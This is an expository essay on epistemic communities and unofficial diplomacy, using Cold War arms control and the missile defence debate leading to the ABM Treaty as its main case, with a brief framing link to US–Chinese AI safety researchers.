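# Epistemic communities and whether experts can build shared understanding between rival states

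## Background on epistemic communities, unofficial diplomacy and missile defence

An epistemic community is a network of experts who share a view of how a problem works and what governments should do about it, and whom officials consult when they are unsure. Political scientists use the idea to explain why governments with different interests sometimes adopt similar policies on technical subjects such as the ozone layer, whaling, banking rules and nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are the hardest case, because the two main governments were preparing for war with each other. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argued that American experts supplied the ideas about arms control that both superpowers came to use. Others hold that power and interests decided the outcome and that experts only assisted. The same disagreement now bears on American and Chinese researchers in advanced AI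 safety, who hope to do for their governments what arms control experts may have done for the superpowers.

### What makes a group of experts an epistemic community

Peter Haas (1992), in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, gave the definition that most later work uses. An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a domain, whose claim to knowledge about policy in that domain carries authority. Its members share four things, which can be illustrated with nuclear arms control. They share values that give them a reason to act, such as the view that preventing a nuclear war matters more than being ahead in one. They share beliefs about cause and effect, such as the belief that missile defences make a first strike more tempting. They share tests of validity, the standards by which they accept or reject a claim. If someone asserts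 that a missile force could survive an attack, they want to see the calculation, and a general's confidence is not enough. They also share a policy enterprise, a practical project to which they apply their expertise, such as persuading governments to limit missile defences by treaty.

Members of an epistemic community can be economists or engineers as well as natural scientists, provided society values what they know. The groups that Haas and his colleagues studied were fairly small. Epistemic communities can be national, working mainly within one country, or transnational, with members in several. Haas expected transnational communities to have more lasting influence, though he counted the American and Soviet arms controllers as two national communities.

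The definition does not require the experts to be right. Haas wrote that such groups provide consensual knowledge without necessarily generating truth, and that he was interested in their influence. So an epistemic community could in principle lead two rival governments to agree on something false.

Lobbies also have common aims and often employ experts, but Haas argues that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if findings contradicted their causal beliefs, while a lobby would carry on. In his example of whaling, the whale biologists formed an epistemic community, while the industry's managers had an economic interest to defend and the environmentalists ran a campaign. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, similarly distinguishes epistemic communities from advocacy networks. Idealism holds an advocacy network together, whereas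 an epistemic community must derive its policy goals from its expert knowledge or lose its authority with officials. Members of a profession share knowledge but lack a common cause. Haas therefore classes economists as a whole as a profession, but says the Keynesians among them might be an epistemic community because they want governments to adopt particular policies.

Real groups rarely fit this definition neatly, and few researchers check whether they do. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, found 638 works that cite Haas's article. These works rarely identify a community by its four shared beliefs and more often use the term loosely for any experts who advise on policy. Haas set a demanding standard of proof. Researchers have to name the members, establish what they believed from their early publications and testimony, trace what they did, and show which credible alternative policies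 their influence shut out. Ideally, they also compare the case with countries where no such group was active.

### Uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalization

Haas explains the influence of experts through uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalization. At first, officials do not understand a problem well enough to know what they want. Often they notice this only after a shock or a crisis, because ministries work by habit. A crisis also weakens the influence of ordinary politics, because leaders can no longer tell who their allies are or which position will serve them, and the usual procedures stop working. Leaders may then turn to specialists.

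Haas was concerned with officials' uncertainty about how a process works and what an action would set off. He excluded uncertainty about another government's intentions and about the odds that a single event will occur. For example, officials may not know what industrial chemicals do to the ozone layer, seven to fifteen miles up, or how the danger of nuclear war changes if one side builds a defence. Uncertainty of this kind is common where the result depends on what other states choose, and where an action has many consequences that anyone can estimate only in part.

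That limits what experts can do for rival states. A physicist can estimate how many warheads would survive an attack, but nothing in Haas's account gives the physicist special authority on whether the rival state's leaders are planning one.

Experts help uncertain officials by interpreting the evidence for them, and their own values and causal beliefs influence that interpretation. They may explain what a policy would lead to, point out links between issues, or rule out options as unworkable. Haas's most ambitious claim is that they can change what a government believes its interests are. For example, a defence minister who had assumed that missile defence must be good for the country might conclude, after listening to them, that the country would be safer without it.

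The experts' ideas become institutionalized if they, or officials who have adopted their views, take up posts in ministries, advisory bodies and international secretariats. Their understanding of the problem then becomes routine and can persist after the crisis. Officials in one state may also influence another state, so ideas can spread between states even if the experts never cross a border.

Haas thought politics affected this process. Leaders sometimes consult experts to justify a decision they have already made, or to have someone to blame if it fails. When the evidence is ambiguous and the experts divide into camps, political considerations tend to settle the issue. He also granted that the international distribution of power strongly affects how far states follow expert advice. In the research that Cross surveys, experts do better when they can reach the top decision-makers, when their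 proposals fit existing norms, and when their competitors are disorganised. Cross's own hypothesis is that internal cohesion matters most, so a united group will persuade more often than a divided one.

### Origins of the concept

The idea of an epistemic community is older than its use in international relations. In 1935 Ludwik Fleck, a Polish microbiologist, described the "thought collective", a group with a common style of thinking. Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) described scientific communities as people who work within a shared paradigm, a set of beliefs and standards for research. According to Cross, the sociologist Burkart Holzner was the first to use the term "epistemic community", in 1968. He later applied it to people who share a faith in the scientific method. Haas thought this too loose, because people who share that faith can interpret ambiguous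 data in opposite ways.

Ernst Haas, Peter's father, brought the concept into international relations and taught both Adler and John Ruggie. He expected an epistemic community to submit its beliefs to tests that outsiders also accept, but Peter Haas required only tests internal to the group and doubted that outsiders could evaluate them. If Peter Haas was right, a Soviet official in the 1960s had no independent way to judge an American strategist's reasoning and had to rely on Soviet experts or on trust.

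In 1975, Ruggie used the term more abstractly. He borrowed "episteme" from the French philosopher Michel Foucault to mean a dominant way of looking at social reality, which includes "mutual expectations and a mutual predictability of intention". Peter Haas applied the term to a concrete set of people whom a researcher could list by name. According to Faculti (2023), Adler has since come to regard the 1992 research programme as incomplete because it neglected practice, meaning what experts and officials do together.

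### Track I, Track 1.5 and Track II

Experts from rival countries often meet through unofficial diplomacy. Track I is official diplomacy between governments. Track II brings together non-officials from each side, such as academics and retired officials. In Track 1.5, serving officials join outside experts but take part in an unofficial capacity, according to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). One example from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, is the China-U.S. Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue, which ran from 2004 until 2019 and included think-tank experts, retired officials and active government and military officials.

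The practice goes back at least to the early 1960s. According to CIPS's *Track Two Diplomacy at Sixty* (2021), the former Australian diplomat John Burton thought it useless to invite officials to such talks, since their job was to defend positions. Burton wanted "influentials", people close to power who knew their government's policy but did not have to speak for it, and used these workshops to help resolve a border dispute between Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore. The American diplomat Joseph Montville later coined the name "Track II", which first appeared in print in 1981. Montville writes in *Track Two Diplomacy* that it is "in no way a substitute" for relations between governments. It lets people explore possible solutions out of public view, without bargaining.

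A dialogue's influence then depends on whether participants take its ideas home. They can do this through confidential briefings and memos, or publicly through speeches and articles. USIP reports that dialogues with some connection to the formal policy process succeed most often. Success is hard to measure, though. CIPS complains that many organisers never set out what a dialogue is supposed to achieve, so nobody can tell afterwards whether it succeeded.

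A Track II dialogue is different from an epistemic community, though people who write about scientists and diplomacy sometimes confuse the two. A dialogue is a series of meetings, and its participants may disagree about almost everything. An epistemic community is a group with shared beliefs, whose members may influence a foreign government through their publications without ever meeting a foreigner.

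### Why a defence can make war more likely

Many arms control experts came to believe that missile defence could make people less safe, even though it destroys incoming warheads. This counterintuitive causal belief is central to the Cold War case and is based on the idea of strategic stability. Strategic stability consists of crisis stability, in which neither side gains by striking first, and arms-race stability, in which neither side gains by building more weapons.

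Robert McNamara's speech "Mutual Deterrence" (1967), given while he was US Secretary of Defense, defines two terms. Assured destruction is the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after absorbing a surprise first strike. First-strike capability is the ability to eliminate the other side's means of retaliating, which takes more than being able to shoot first. Deterrence holds as long as both sides have assured destruction and neither has a first-strike capability.

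An example with invented numbers shows how a defence can upset this. Countries A and B have 1,000 warheads each. Whichever strikes first destroys 900 of the other's warheads on the ground, which leaves 100 for retaliation. A then builds a defence around its cities that can stop 100 warheads.

| Course of the war | Warheads fired at A | Landing on A without the defence | Landing on A with the defence |
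|---|---|---|---|
| B strikes first | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 |
| A strikes first, B retaliates | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The defence hardly helps A against a full first strike, since 900 warheads still land, but it stops every warhead fired in retaliation. Before A built it, A could expect 100 nuclear explosions in return for an attack, which was enough to deter it. In his 1967 speech, McNamara estimated that 400 American warheads would destroy over a third of the Soviet Union's population and half of its industry. With the defence in place, A can attack without suffering any damage from retaliation.

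B can also calculate that 900 of its warheads will get through if it fires first, and none will if it waits and A fires first. In a crisis, B therefore has a reason to shoot early, which gives A a reason to worry and to shoot earlier still. Fear of what the other side might do, with little time to decide, is enough to create this pressure, even if neither side is aggressive.

Outside a crisis, B's obvious response is to build more warheads. If a first strike still destroys 900, B needs 1,100, so that 200 survive, the defence stops 100 and 100 land. But A may be able to expand its attack as B's force grows. If a first strike destroys nine tenths of whatever B has, B needs 2,000 warheads to keep 200. A defence that stops 100 warheads could therefore lead B to build anywhere from 100 to 1,000 new ones. A then faces a larger force that B could also use for a first strike, and may well respond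 in turn. After both countries have spent money on this round, A must still expect 100 warheads to land in retaliation, as it did at the beginning.

McNamara made this case to President Johnson in late 1966. If the United States defended its cities, he wrote in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, the Soviet Union would have to enlarge its offensive force, and "we would be no better off than we were before". The memorandum also shows the United States reacting to Soviet defences. The Soviets had begun to build a defence around Moscow, and McNamara told Johnson that the United States had spent about $1.2 billion in five or six years on devices to help its missiles get past defences. He called this pattern the "action-reaction phenomenon" in a 1967 speech announcing an American missile defence deployment, as the University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces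 ABM Deployment* records.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff did not accept the conclusion. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, they agreed that no system could fully protect the country from an all-out Soviet attack, but argued that saving some lives and some of the retaliatory force would justify the expense. Their point about the retaliatory force is a good one, because the argument against defences depends on what they defend. *Putin and Missile Defense Malaise* discusses defending missile silos to make the missiles less vulnerable to a first strike. In the example, if A used its interceptors to save 100 of its warheads from B's attack, A would have 200 left to retaliate with instead of 100, and B would have less reason to strike. McNamara allowed in his memorandum that a limited system might be worth its cost for this purpose, or against accidental launches or a small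 Chinese attack.

Another objection is that no sane leader would stake a country on a defence being perfect. If the interceptors stopped 90 of the 100 warheads, ten would still land. This weakens the claim about crises, which depends on a leader trusting the defence or fearing that the other side trusts it, but it weakens the claim about arms races much less. McNamara said that American planners had to assume "a worst plausible case", and planners elsewhere are likely to be as cautious, so a defence that probably would not work can still provoke a build-up. In *National Missile Defense and the Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, Glaser and Fetter (2001) examined a later American system meant to counter small hostile states. They thought simple countermeasures would defeat it, but still expected it to lead to a Chinese nuclear build-up, since China then had only about 20 missiles able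 to reach the United States.

The argument still has opponents. One of them, the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), describes the two fears behind the argument, that of provoking an arms race and that of pushing an adversary to strike first in a crisis. Peters (2026), in *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, would give up mutual vulnerability altogether, and argues that any two of three equal nuclear powers could combine to gain first-strike superiority over the third. The arithmetic for A and B does not cover that case.

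### Shared understanding and common knowledge

Even if American and Soviet physicists agree on every calculation about missile defence, their agreement alone does not make either government safer. Haas notes that members of an epistemic community share an outlook with each other, but not necessarily with anyone else.

Suppose next that each group persuades its own government. Both governments now believe that defences are dangerous, but neither knows that the other believes it. When Washington sees new radars near Moscow, it may take them for the start of a nationwide shield and order more warheads. The result is an arms race between two governments that agree about defences. The situation improves if each learns what the other believes, but Moscow may still not know that Washington has learned Moscow's view. Moscow will then expect Washington to misread the radars, and will prepare for it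 to order more warheads.

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Private reports are a poor way to produce common knowledge, because the recipient of a report cannot be sure the sender knows it arrived. A public act that both sides witness works much better.

A shared understanding consists of meanings and expectations that exist between the parties and guide their dealings, whatever each privately believes. Opposing soldiers who stop firing at a white flag have one, though they may agree on nothing else. Ruggie's "mutual predictability of intention" is close to this idea. Two governments might share an understanding that a certain kind of radar counts as a provocation but have quite different theories of why. It can also be common knowledge between them that they disagree.

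Over lunch at the Glassboro summit in June 1967, McNamara explained to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why missile defences were destabilising. Kosygin was "bemused", according to the National Security Archive (2021). Both governments now knew the American argument, but Washington had no assurance that Moscow accepted it. Five years later both signed the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences. Its preamble states that such limits would help to curb the race in offensive arms and reduce the risk of nuclear war (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, 1972). The signatures made it common knowledge that both governments had endorsed this statement, but either could have signed for reasons other than believing it.

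## Adler's argument that American experts supplied the ideas both superpowers used

In Adler's account, American experts worked out a theory of arms control in the United States, arguing mostly with other Americans. Their government adopted it as the basis for negotiating with Moscow, and the ideas gained Soviet adherents afterwards. Adler describes Pugwash, a series of international meetings of scientists that began in 1957, as a "switchboard". On this view, Pugwash connected people who had things to tell each other but was not the source of the theory.

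This makes the argument easier to defend. Adler only has to show that a national group had new ideas, that its government adopted them partly because of the group's advice, and that the Soviet government later came to use them. He does not have to show that American and Soviet scientists ever formed a single group with common beliefs.

### Five variables and an evolutionary model

Adler takes his framework partly from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who compared the growth of scientific concepts to evolution. Its five variables are variation, innovation, selection, diffusion and effective modification.

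Variation refers to the competing ideas in circulation. In the United States after 1945, these ranged from world government and the abolition of nuclear weapons to plans for winning a nuclear war. Innovation happens when experts turn some of these ideas into a new way of understanding the problem, with matching policies. Selection is the political process by which a government adopts some expert ideas and not others. Diffusion is the spread of the selected ideas to other countries, through direct contact or publications and official statements. Effective modification is the lasting change in what governments expect and do, which here includes the limits on missile defence that both superpowers accepted in 1972.

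Experts have much more control over innovation than over selection. A president may adopt an idea because it suits a coalition in Congress, and may ignore a better one that does not. So Adler can accept that politics determined which ideas presidents adopted and still hold that experts mattered, because politicians can only choose among the ideas they are offered.

Adler and Peter Haas developed the model in *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program* (1992), their joint conclusion to the journal issue that carried both their articles. They treat evolution as a metaphor. In the Spanish translation, *Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial y la creación de un programa* (2009), they explain that failed ideas do not die out as failed species do, because people shelve them and may reinterpret them later. They also compare institutions to skeletons.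 Once birds had bones suited to flight, they could not start over and evolve into something else. Similarly, the first experts to frame a problem restrict the choices of everyone who comes later.

The history of missile defence fits the view that governments could take up or drop the experts' ideas better than the view that those ideas became a permanent part of policy. President Reagan revived the idea of a nationwide defence in 1983, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. The treaty had lasted thirty years, which is a long time for an arms agreement.

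### The strategists and the scientists

The American community drew on strategists and scientists. The strategists were mainly economists, mathematicians and political scientists, many of them at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked largely for the Air Force. The scientists were physicists and engineers who had built radar and atomic bombs during the Second World War and continued to advise the government afterwards.

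At RAND, the mathematician Albert Wohlstetter studied how many American bombers, and later missiles, would survive a Soviet surprise attack. His findings worried his colleagues so much that vulnerability became a near-obsession there, according to the journalist Fred Kaplan, whom Adler quotes. In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter argued to a wider public that deterrence required "a capability to strike second". Many officials thought the United States could deter an attack by matching the Soviet Union bomber for bomber and missile for missile. A count of weapons before the war was a poor measure of the capability to strike second, because a single obsolete bomb might destroy many modern aircraft on the ground.

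Thomas Schelling, an economist who spent a year at RAND, applied this reasoning to both sides. Soviet generals who feared losing their missiles might shoot early, so the United States had an interest in the safety of those missiles. In a passage that Adler quotes, the historian Marc Trachtenberg explains that most senior officers found this odd because it seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not aim at Soviet forces, and perhaps not defend its own cities even if it could.

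The scientists arrived at a similar view by another route. In the early 1950s, twenty or more physicists took part in Project Charles, a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It concluded that the United States could defend itself against Soviet bombers and should start promptly. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer, was staff director of a study for the Gaither Committee, which examined how to protect the country from nuclear attack. He later wrote that its conclusions persuaded him that protecting the population in a global nuclear war was not really feasible. This may not have been a reversal by the scientists, because bombers and long-range missiles are different technical problems. Still, Wiesner's account fits Haas's expectation that members of an epistemic community will be ready to follow findings.

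In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. President Eisenhower responded by bringing scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee, under James Killian, the president of MIT. Its first eighteen members included Wiesner and the physicists Hans Bethe and Herbert York. Here Adler's case closely fits Haas's account of how officials turn to specialists after a shock.

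### The Surprise Attack Conference of 1958

The first attempt to discuss these matters with Soviet experts failed. In June 1958 the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, asked the science advisers to study ways to reduce the danger of surprise attack. In *Letter From Killian to John Foster Dulles*, Killian warned that this problem was "wholly different in kind and in magnitude" from detecting nuclear tests, which American and Soviet experts were then discussing in Geneva. Seismologists could estimate how large an underground explosion had to be for an instrument to detect it, but there was no comparable way to specify what would make a surprise attack less likely. Killian thought the subject needed a more general analysis.

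The Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958) prepared for what it called "discussions (not negotiations)" between experts. The discussions opened in Geneva that November and ended after about five weeks without agreement. Western delegates wanted to discuss how to observe and inspect forces, while Soviet delegates wanted political measures such as troop reductions in Europe. Johan Holst, a Norwegian strategist whose study Adler uses, observed that the Westerners often expected to convince the Soviets by logical argument.

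The conference did more for the Americans' understanding than for relations with Moscow. It brought strategists and scientists together on one problem. Wohlstetter advised the American delegation, according to the Air Force magazine that reprinted his *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. The work also showed the limits of inspection. If an inspector reports that bombers are being fuelled, a government whose forces can survive an attack has time to wait, but one with vulnerable forces learns only that it must decide within minutes whether to strike first.

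Afterwards, in *Letter From Killian to Herter*, Killian told the State Department that the advisers were strongly convinced the country needed "better preparation and deeper understanding" of the technical problems of arms limitation. This sequence supports Adler's claim that the theory was American before it was international. In 1958 the Americans had no settled doctrine to share, and they developed one after a failed meeting with the people they hoped to persuade.

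### Arms control becomes a doctrine

The doctrine reached a large public in the autumn of 1960 through *Arms Control*, a special issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Adler reports that an enlarged book version sold out its first printing of 20,000 copies and went into a second, which was unprecedented for such a specialised work. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin treated arms control as a form of military cooperation between enemies, meant to make war less likely, less destructive and less costly to prepare for. It did not have to mean fewer weapons. A government could improve stability by putting missiles in hardened silos or on submarines, but could damage it by cutting its force so far that a small attack might destroy what remained.

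This set arms control apart from disarmament, which had dominated negotiations since 1946. In congressional testimony in 1969, Schelling contrasted the "serious and businesslike prospects" for talks on strategic weapons with the "fantasy and pretense" about complete disarmament at the start of the decade. He said that concern for the vulnerability of retaliatory forces had become the main criterion both for choosing a weapons system and for designing an agreement with the Soviet Union. Schelling was not an impartial witness, since he was describing the success of his own ideas, but his account of the change is specific enough to check.

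The contributors to *Daedalus* were divided. Wiesner wrote the foreword, but the issue also included articles by Edward Teller, the physicist who had championed the hydrogen bomb, and Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist known for analysing how a country might survive a nuclear war. Adler regards the community as a collection of factions with some common ground against rivals. Some of its scientists still preferred disarmament and accepted arms control as a temporary measure. Adler and Haas describe arms control as a compromise between doves who wanted general disarmament and hawks who wanted military superiority.

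This group was looser than Haas's definition suggests. Its members shared a policy project and a way of analysing force survival, but not all had the same ultimate goal. Their differences also count against Cross's hypothesis that internal cohesion matters most. The looseness may have helped, because a senator could support arms control either as a first step towards disarmament or as a cheaper way to stay armed.

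### The experts who favoured superiority

Adler also identifies a rival community of experts, who wanted the United States to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. He traces the division to two books published in 1946. In *The Absolute Weapon*, Bernard Brodie argued that the main purpose of armed forces had been to win wars and must now be to avert them. William Borden, in *There Will Be No Time*, thought nuclear weapons could be used in war like other weapons. He expected each side to aim at military installations and spare cities, and he thought active defences would be useful and one side could win.

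Adler places Wohlstetter among the arms controllers' rivals, although his work on vulnerability had been so important to them. Both groups accepted that forces had to survive a surprise attack, but they disagreed about the value of any advantage beyond that. Supporters of superiority thought a stronger force would make the Soviet Union back down in a crisis and limit the damage if war came. Arms controllers expected Moscow to match any such advantage, and thought neither side could use it in the meantime without risking its own cities.

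The calculations could not settle this, because the answer depended on what Soviet leaders would do. The government could therefore choose which experts to follow. This weakens any claim that technical knowledge led it to arms control, and it explains why selection is so important in Adler's model. An epistemic community can also lead governments to deploy weapons as well as limit them. Adler and Haas mention evidence that a rival expert group chaired by Wohlstetter, the European-American Workshop, induced NATO in the late 1970s to deploy Pershing II missiles in response to new Soviet missiles.

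In a recent book, the historian Benjamin Wilson questions the arms controllers' independence. He argues that the scientists looked progressive but protected existing arrangements and kept more radical changes from being considered, according to Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025). According to Publishers Weekly's summary of the book, *Strange Stability*, Wilson shows that the scientists who advised the government and warned the public were also developing the weapons, and so had a financial incentive to escalate the arms race.

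If Wilson is right, Haas's distinction between an epistemic community and an interest group is hard to apply here. Wilson still accepts that the experts had influence, since he blames them for it. Money also doesn't easily explain why so many of them opposed missile defence, a large programme that would have needed their skills. Wilson's point about radical alternatives is consistent with Adler and Haas's finding that, across their cases, politicians mostly selected communities whose proposals were moderate and reformist.

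### Kennedy's appointments and the persuasion of McNamara

The arms controllers gained office when John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961. Wiesner became his science adviser. Robert McNamara, who came to the Pentagon from the Ford Motor Company knowing little about nuclear strategy, hired several analysts from RAND. Later that year Congress created a permanent agency for the subject, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In Haas's terms, these appointments and the new agency institutionalized the experts' ideas.

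The new administration took only some of the advice. It invested heavily in missiles that could survive an attack, as the theory recommended, but it also built about 1,000 Minuteman missiles, although Wiesner argued for fewer. McNamara was at first attracted to a strategy closer to the rivals' view. In a June 1962 speech, he proposed that in a nuclear war the United States should aim at Soviet military forces and try to spare cities. He moved towards assured destruction over the next few years, partly because a strategy of destroying Soviet missiles gave the Air Force a reason to ask for more missiles whenever the Soviet Union built some.

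Scientists inside and outside the Pentagon lobbied McNamara on missile defence for years. In 1964, Wiesner and York published an article arguing that the arms race was making both countries less secure and that technology offered no solution. Paul Nitze, a senior official in the opposing camp, called the article "outrageous", according to a history Adler cites. In January 1967, President Johnson assembled the current and former White House science advisers and Pentagon research directors, and asked whether a defence against a Soviet attack would work and whether he should deploy one. They all advised against deployment.

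By the summer of 1967 McNamara had made the same case against missile defence to both Johnson and Kosygin. Yet that September he announced that the United States would build a limited missile defence called Sentinel, officially against China. Congress and the Joint Chiefs wanted a system, and an election was a year away. The experts had persuaded the responsible minister, but that was not enough to get their policy selected.

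### The hotline

The direct communications link between Washington and Moscow is a smaller example of an idea that can be traced from a theorist to an agreement. Adler reconstructs its history from interviews and a book by the negotiation specialist William Ury. In the late 1950s, Schelling was studying how misunderstanding might start a war. A government that saw an ambiguous movement of forces, or suffered an accidental explosion, might want to reassure its rival within minutes, but diplomats had no reliable way to do so. Schelling suggested a permanent channel between the two governments. He promoted the idea among officials and returned to it in 1961, when he led a government study of accidental war. In 1962, the United States included communications among the measures it proposed at disarmament talks.

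The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed both governments why they needed a direct link. Messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to transmit, translate and deliver. Khrushchev had his final message broadcast on Moscow radio, partly to save time. In June 1963 the two governments signed an agreement to set up a teleprinter link. Adler and Haas write that the crisis demonstrated in practice what the arms control experts had begun to argue.

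It is harder to show that Schelling was necessary. Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, had campaigned publicly for a similar link in 1960, and after waiting for each other's messages in October 1962, the two leaders hardly needed game theory to understand why one would be useful. The experts probably contributed by getting a detailed proposal to officials before the crisis, so that agreement took eight months instead of years.

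The hotline was also unusually easy to agree on. It cost little, neither side gave up a weapon, and each could use it without accepting the other's view of deterrence. Its adoption is good evidence that the Soviet Union could take up an American idea, but weaker evidence that experts could change what either government thought its interests were. Limits on missile defence were a much harder test of experts' influence.

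### The missile defence debate of 1968–69

Sentinel turned an expert dispute into a public one. Adler describes a plan for fifteen sites in the continental United States and one each in Alaska and Hawaii. Some were near large cities, and residents began to object when they learned that the interceptors carried nuclear warheads. Scientists who had lost the argument inside the government now had allies among the public, and they spoke at local meetings and testified in Congress.

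In March 1969 President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which used the same components but would mainly defend Minuteman silos, along with Washington. The change was awkward for opponents, who had mainly argued against defending cities. They argued instead that Safeguard would not work well, that its few large radars were easy targets, and that Moscow could not rule out its later expansion to defend cities.

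Herman Kahn, who supported missile defence, complained that about ninety percent of the scientists who normally spoke in public or advised part-time on defence were against it. The political scientist Michael Brenner, whom Adler quotes, credited the scientists with carefully separating the questions science could answer from those that needed judgement. He thought they discredited the administration's "simple equation that more arms means more security".

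The American experts disagreed about how many Minuteman missiles would survive a large Soviet attack without any defence. George Rathjens of MIT, who opposed the Safeguard missile defence system, estimated about a quarter. Wohlstetter used different assumptions about Soviet warheads and estimated about five percent. In 1971 a committee of the Operations Research Society of America sided largely with Wohlstetter on the quality of the analysis. The arms controllers had said that their shared standards of calculation were a reason to trust them, but the committee applied such standards and found against some of them.

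In August 1969 the arms controllers lost a Senate vote on an amendment to stop Safeguard. Senators split 50 to 50, and Vice President Spiro Agnew cast a further vote against it. Congress had rarely challenged a major strategic weapon that the president wanted, so even a defeat showed how much the debate had changed. The close vote also meant that Nixon could fund the programme but not easily expand it.

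Haas's standard of proof is whether experts shut out alternatives, and by that standard these experts partly succeeded. They helped make a thick missile defence of American cities, which its supporters had wanted in the mid-1960s, politically very difficult, but they did not shut out missile defence altogether. Residents, most of whom had no theory of strategic stability, also made a thick defence harder to pursue because they did not want nuclear warheads near their homes.

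### An "imaginary" science

Adler calls nuclear strategy an "imaginary" science because no two nuclear-armed states had ever fought a nuclear war. Strategists could measure the yield of a warhead and the strength of a silo, but they had never observed how leaders behave when they believe missiles are on the way, so they used models, games and analogies. Adler argues that the resulting theories shaped leaders' expectations of what a nuclear war would be like and how they might control it.

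This gave experts unusual authority. Generals' experience of earlier wars was of doubtful use, and nobody could refute the strategists by experiment. Whale biologists who overestimate a population will eventually find fewer whales than they predicted, but the equivalent test of nuclear deterrence would be a nuclear war, which nobody wanted and which might leave no one alive to correct the theory.

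Some of the theory could still be self-fulfilling. Suppose two governments think as the arms controllers do, and each must choose whether to build a nationwide missile defence. The table gives invented values for one government's results, with higher numbers better.

| Its own choice | The rival restrains itself | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain itself | 3 | 0 |
| Build | 2 | 2 |

If the government is sure that its rival will show restraint, it prefers restraint, because 3 is better than 2. If it is sure that its rival will build, it prefers to build. When it is unsure, let *p* be its estimate of the probability that the rival will show restraint. Restraint is then worth 3*p* on average and building is worth 2, so the government should hold back only if *p* is greater than two thirds. If both governments expect restraint, both will hold back, and if both expect a build-up, both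 will build, so either expectation proves correct. Adler and Haas argue more generally that international politics may have several equilibria, or stable outcomes, and that epistemic communities help determine which one governments reach.

Suppose the government believes superiority is useful, and values building alone at 4 instead of 2. Building is then worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*, which is always more than 3*p*. The government will build no matter what it expects its rival to do, so reassurance is useless. The arms controllers therefore had to change beliefs about both what superiority was worth and what the rival would do. Experts within one country can work on the first belief, but the second also depends on evidence from the other side, such as speeches, restraint and treaties.

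Schelling saw this process in the fact that no government had used a nuclear weapon since 1945. He told Congress in 1969 that expectations of non-use were "somewhat self confirming" and grew stronger every year. Belief can confirm only part of a theory of deterrence, because it does not make a silo stronger or an interceptor more accurate, and a government that trusts a false estimate of either could discover the error in a nuclear attack. The opposing theory could confirm itself too. If both sides prepare to fight and win a nuclear war, each will see the other's preparations as proof that it was right to prepare. The apparent success of arms control is therefore weak evidence that its account of deterrence was correct, though it is better evidence that this account was a safer theory for two governments to share.

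### The fourth face of hegemony

American experts developed their theory by thinking about American security, and Soviet officials later used it to think about Soviet security. Adler calls this kind of influence the "fourth face of hegemony". Political scientists use "faces of power" to mean the different ways an actor can get what it wants, such as winning an open dispute or keeping an issue off the agenda. Here, a powerful country supplies the concepts its rival uses to understand the problem. A Soviet negotiator who argued that an American weapon threatened strategic stability was using an American idea, even if he won the argument.

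This raises the suspicion that the experts simply served American power. Adler and Haas reply that in none of their cases did an epistemic community merely speak for the leading state, even where their interests overlapped. The arms control case offers some support. Adler lists several other reasons why Soviet leaders signed a treaty, including their belief that the Americans were well ahead in technology. A doctrine designed to serve American power would be unlikely to have limited a field in which the United States was ahead. But a wealthy country might have chosen those limits anyway to avoid an expensive race.

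Adler and Haas also concede that if experts gain influence in only one country, their influence abroad depends entirely on how much influence that country has over others. A transnational community can work on several governments at once, but the American arms controllers began with only their own, and their ideas reached Moscow as the negotiating position of a superpower. The same ideas from an equally capable group of experts in Sweden would have had much less chance of influencing Soviet policy. Adler therefore includes power in his explanation of how the ideas spread, but he denies that power alone explains what those ideas were.

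### The conditions for influence

In their joint conclusion, Adler and Haas compare arms control with cases such as whaling, food aid and the ozone layer to identify conditions under which experts tend to succeed. They repeatedly note that experts have most influence when an issue is new and officials have not yet taken positions. Once officials know the subject, they look for experts who already agree with them and use them to justify a policy or work out its details. McNamara in 1961 was close to the first situation, but by 1969 Nixon and most senators had taken positions and could find a distinguished scientist to support either side.

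The communities in these studies usually had fewer than thirty-five members, and some had far fewer. Members needed the respect of their own disciplines and access to decision-makers, and these mattered more than the community's size. Groups that could build a compromise did better than those that tried to convince everybody of their preferred policy. Communities kept their influence as long as their members broadly agreed. When the whale biologists split over new methods of estimating populations, for instance, their community broke into smaller groups and officials listened to them less.

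Adler and Haas expect communities that turn out to be right to last longer. But they think cooperation depends on governments sharing an understanding of cause and effect, so that each can follow the reasoning behind the other's decisions. The practice can continue after its founders are gone, and by 1992 officials took arms control for granted as a normal part of government, like diplomacy.

Adler and Haas also found that politicians accept expert advice much more readily once changed circumstances mean they give up little by following it. They say that strategic parity, the rough equality in long-range forces that the Soviet Union reached around 1970, made both governments more willing to select the experts' ideas. This is a serious complication for Adler's argument, because the main ideas were in print by 1961 but the treaty came only in 1972, after the balance of forces had changed. Parity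 may therefore explain the timing better than the theory does, but it does not explain why the two governments limited defences rather than racing to build them.

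## The argument that direct contact between scientists changed Soviet policy

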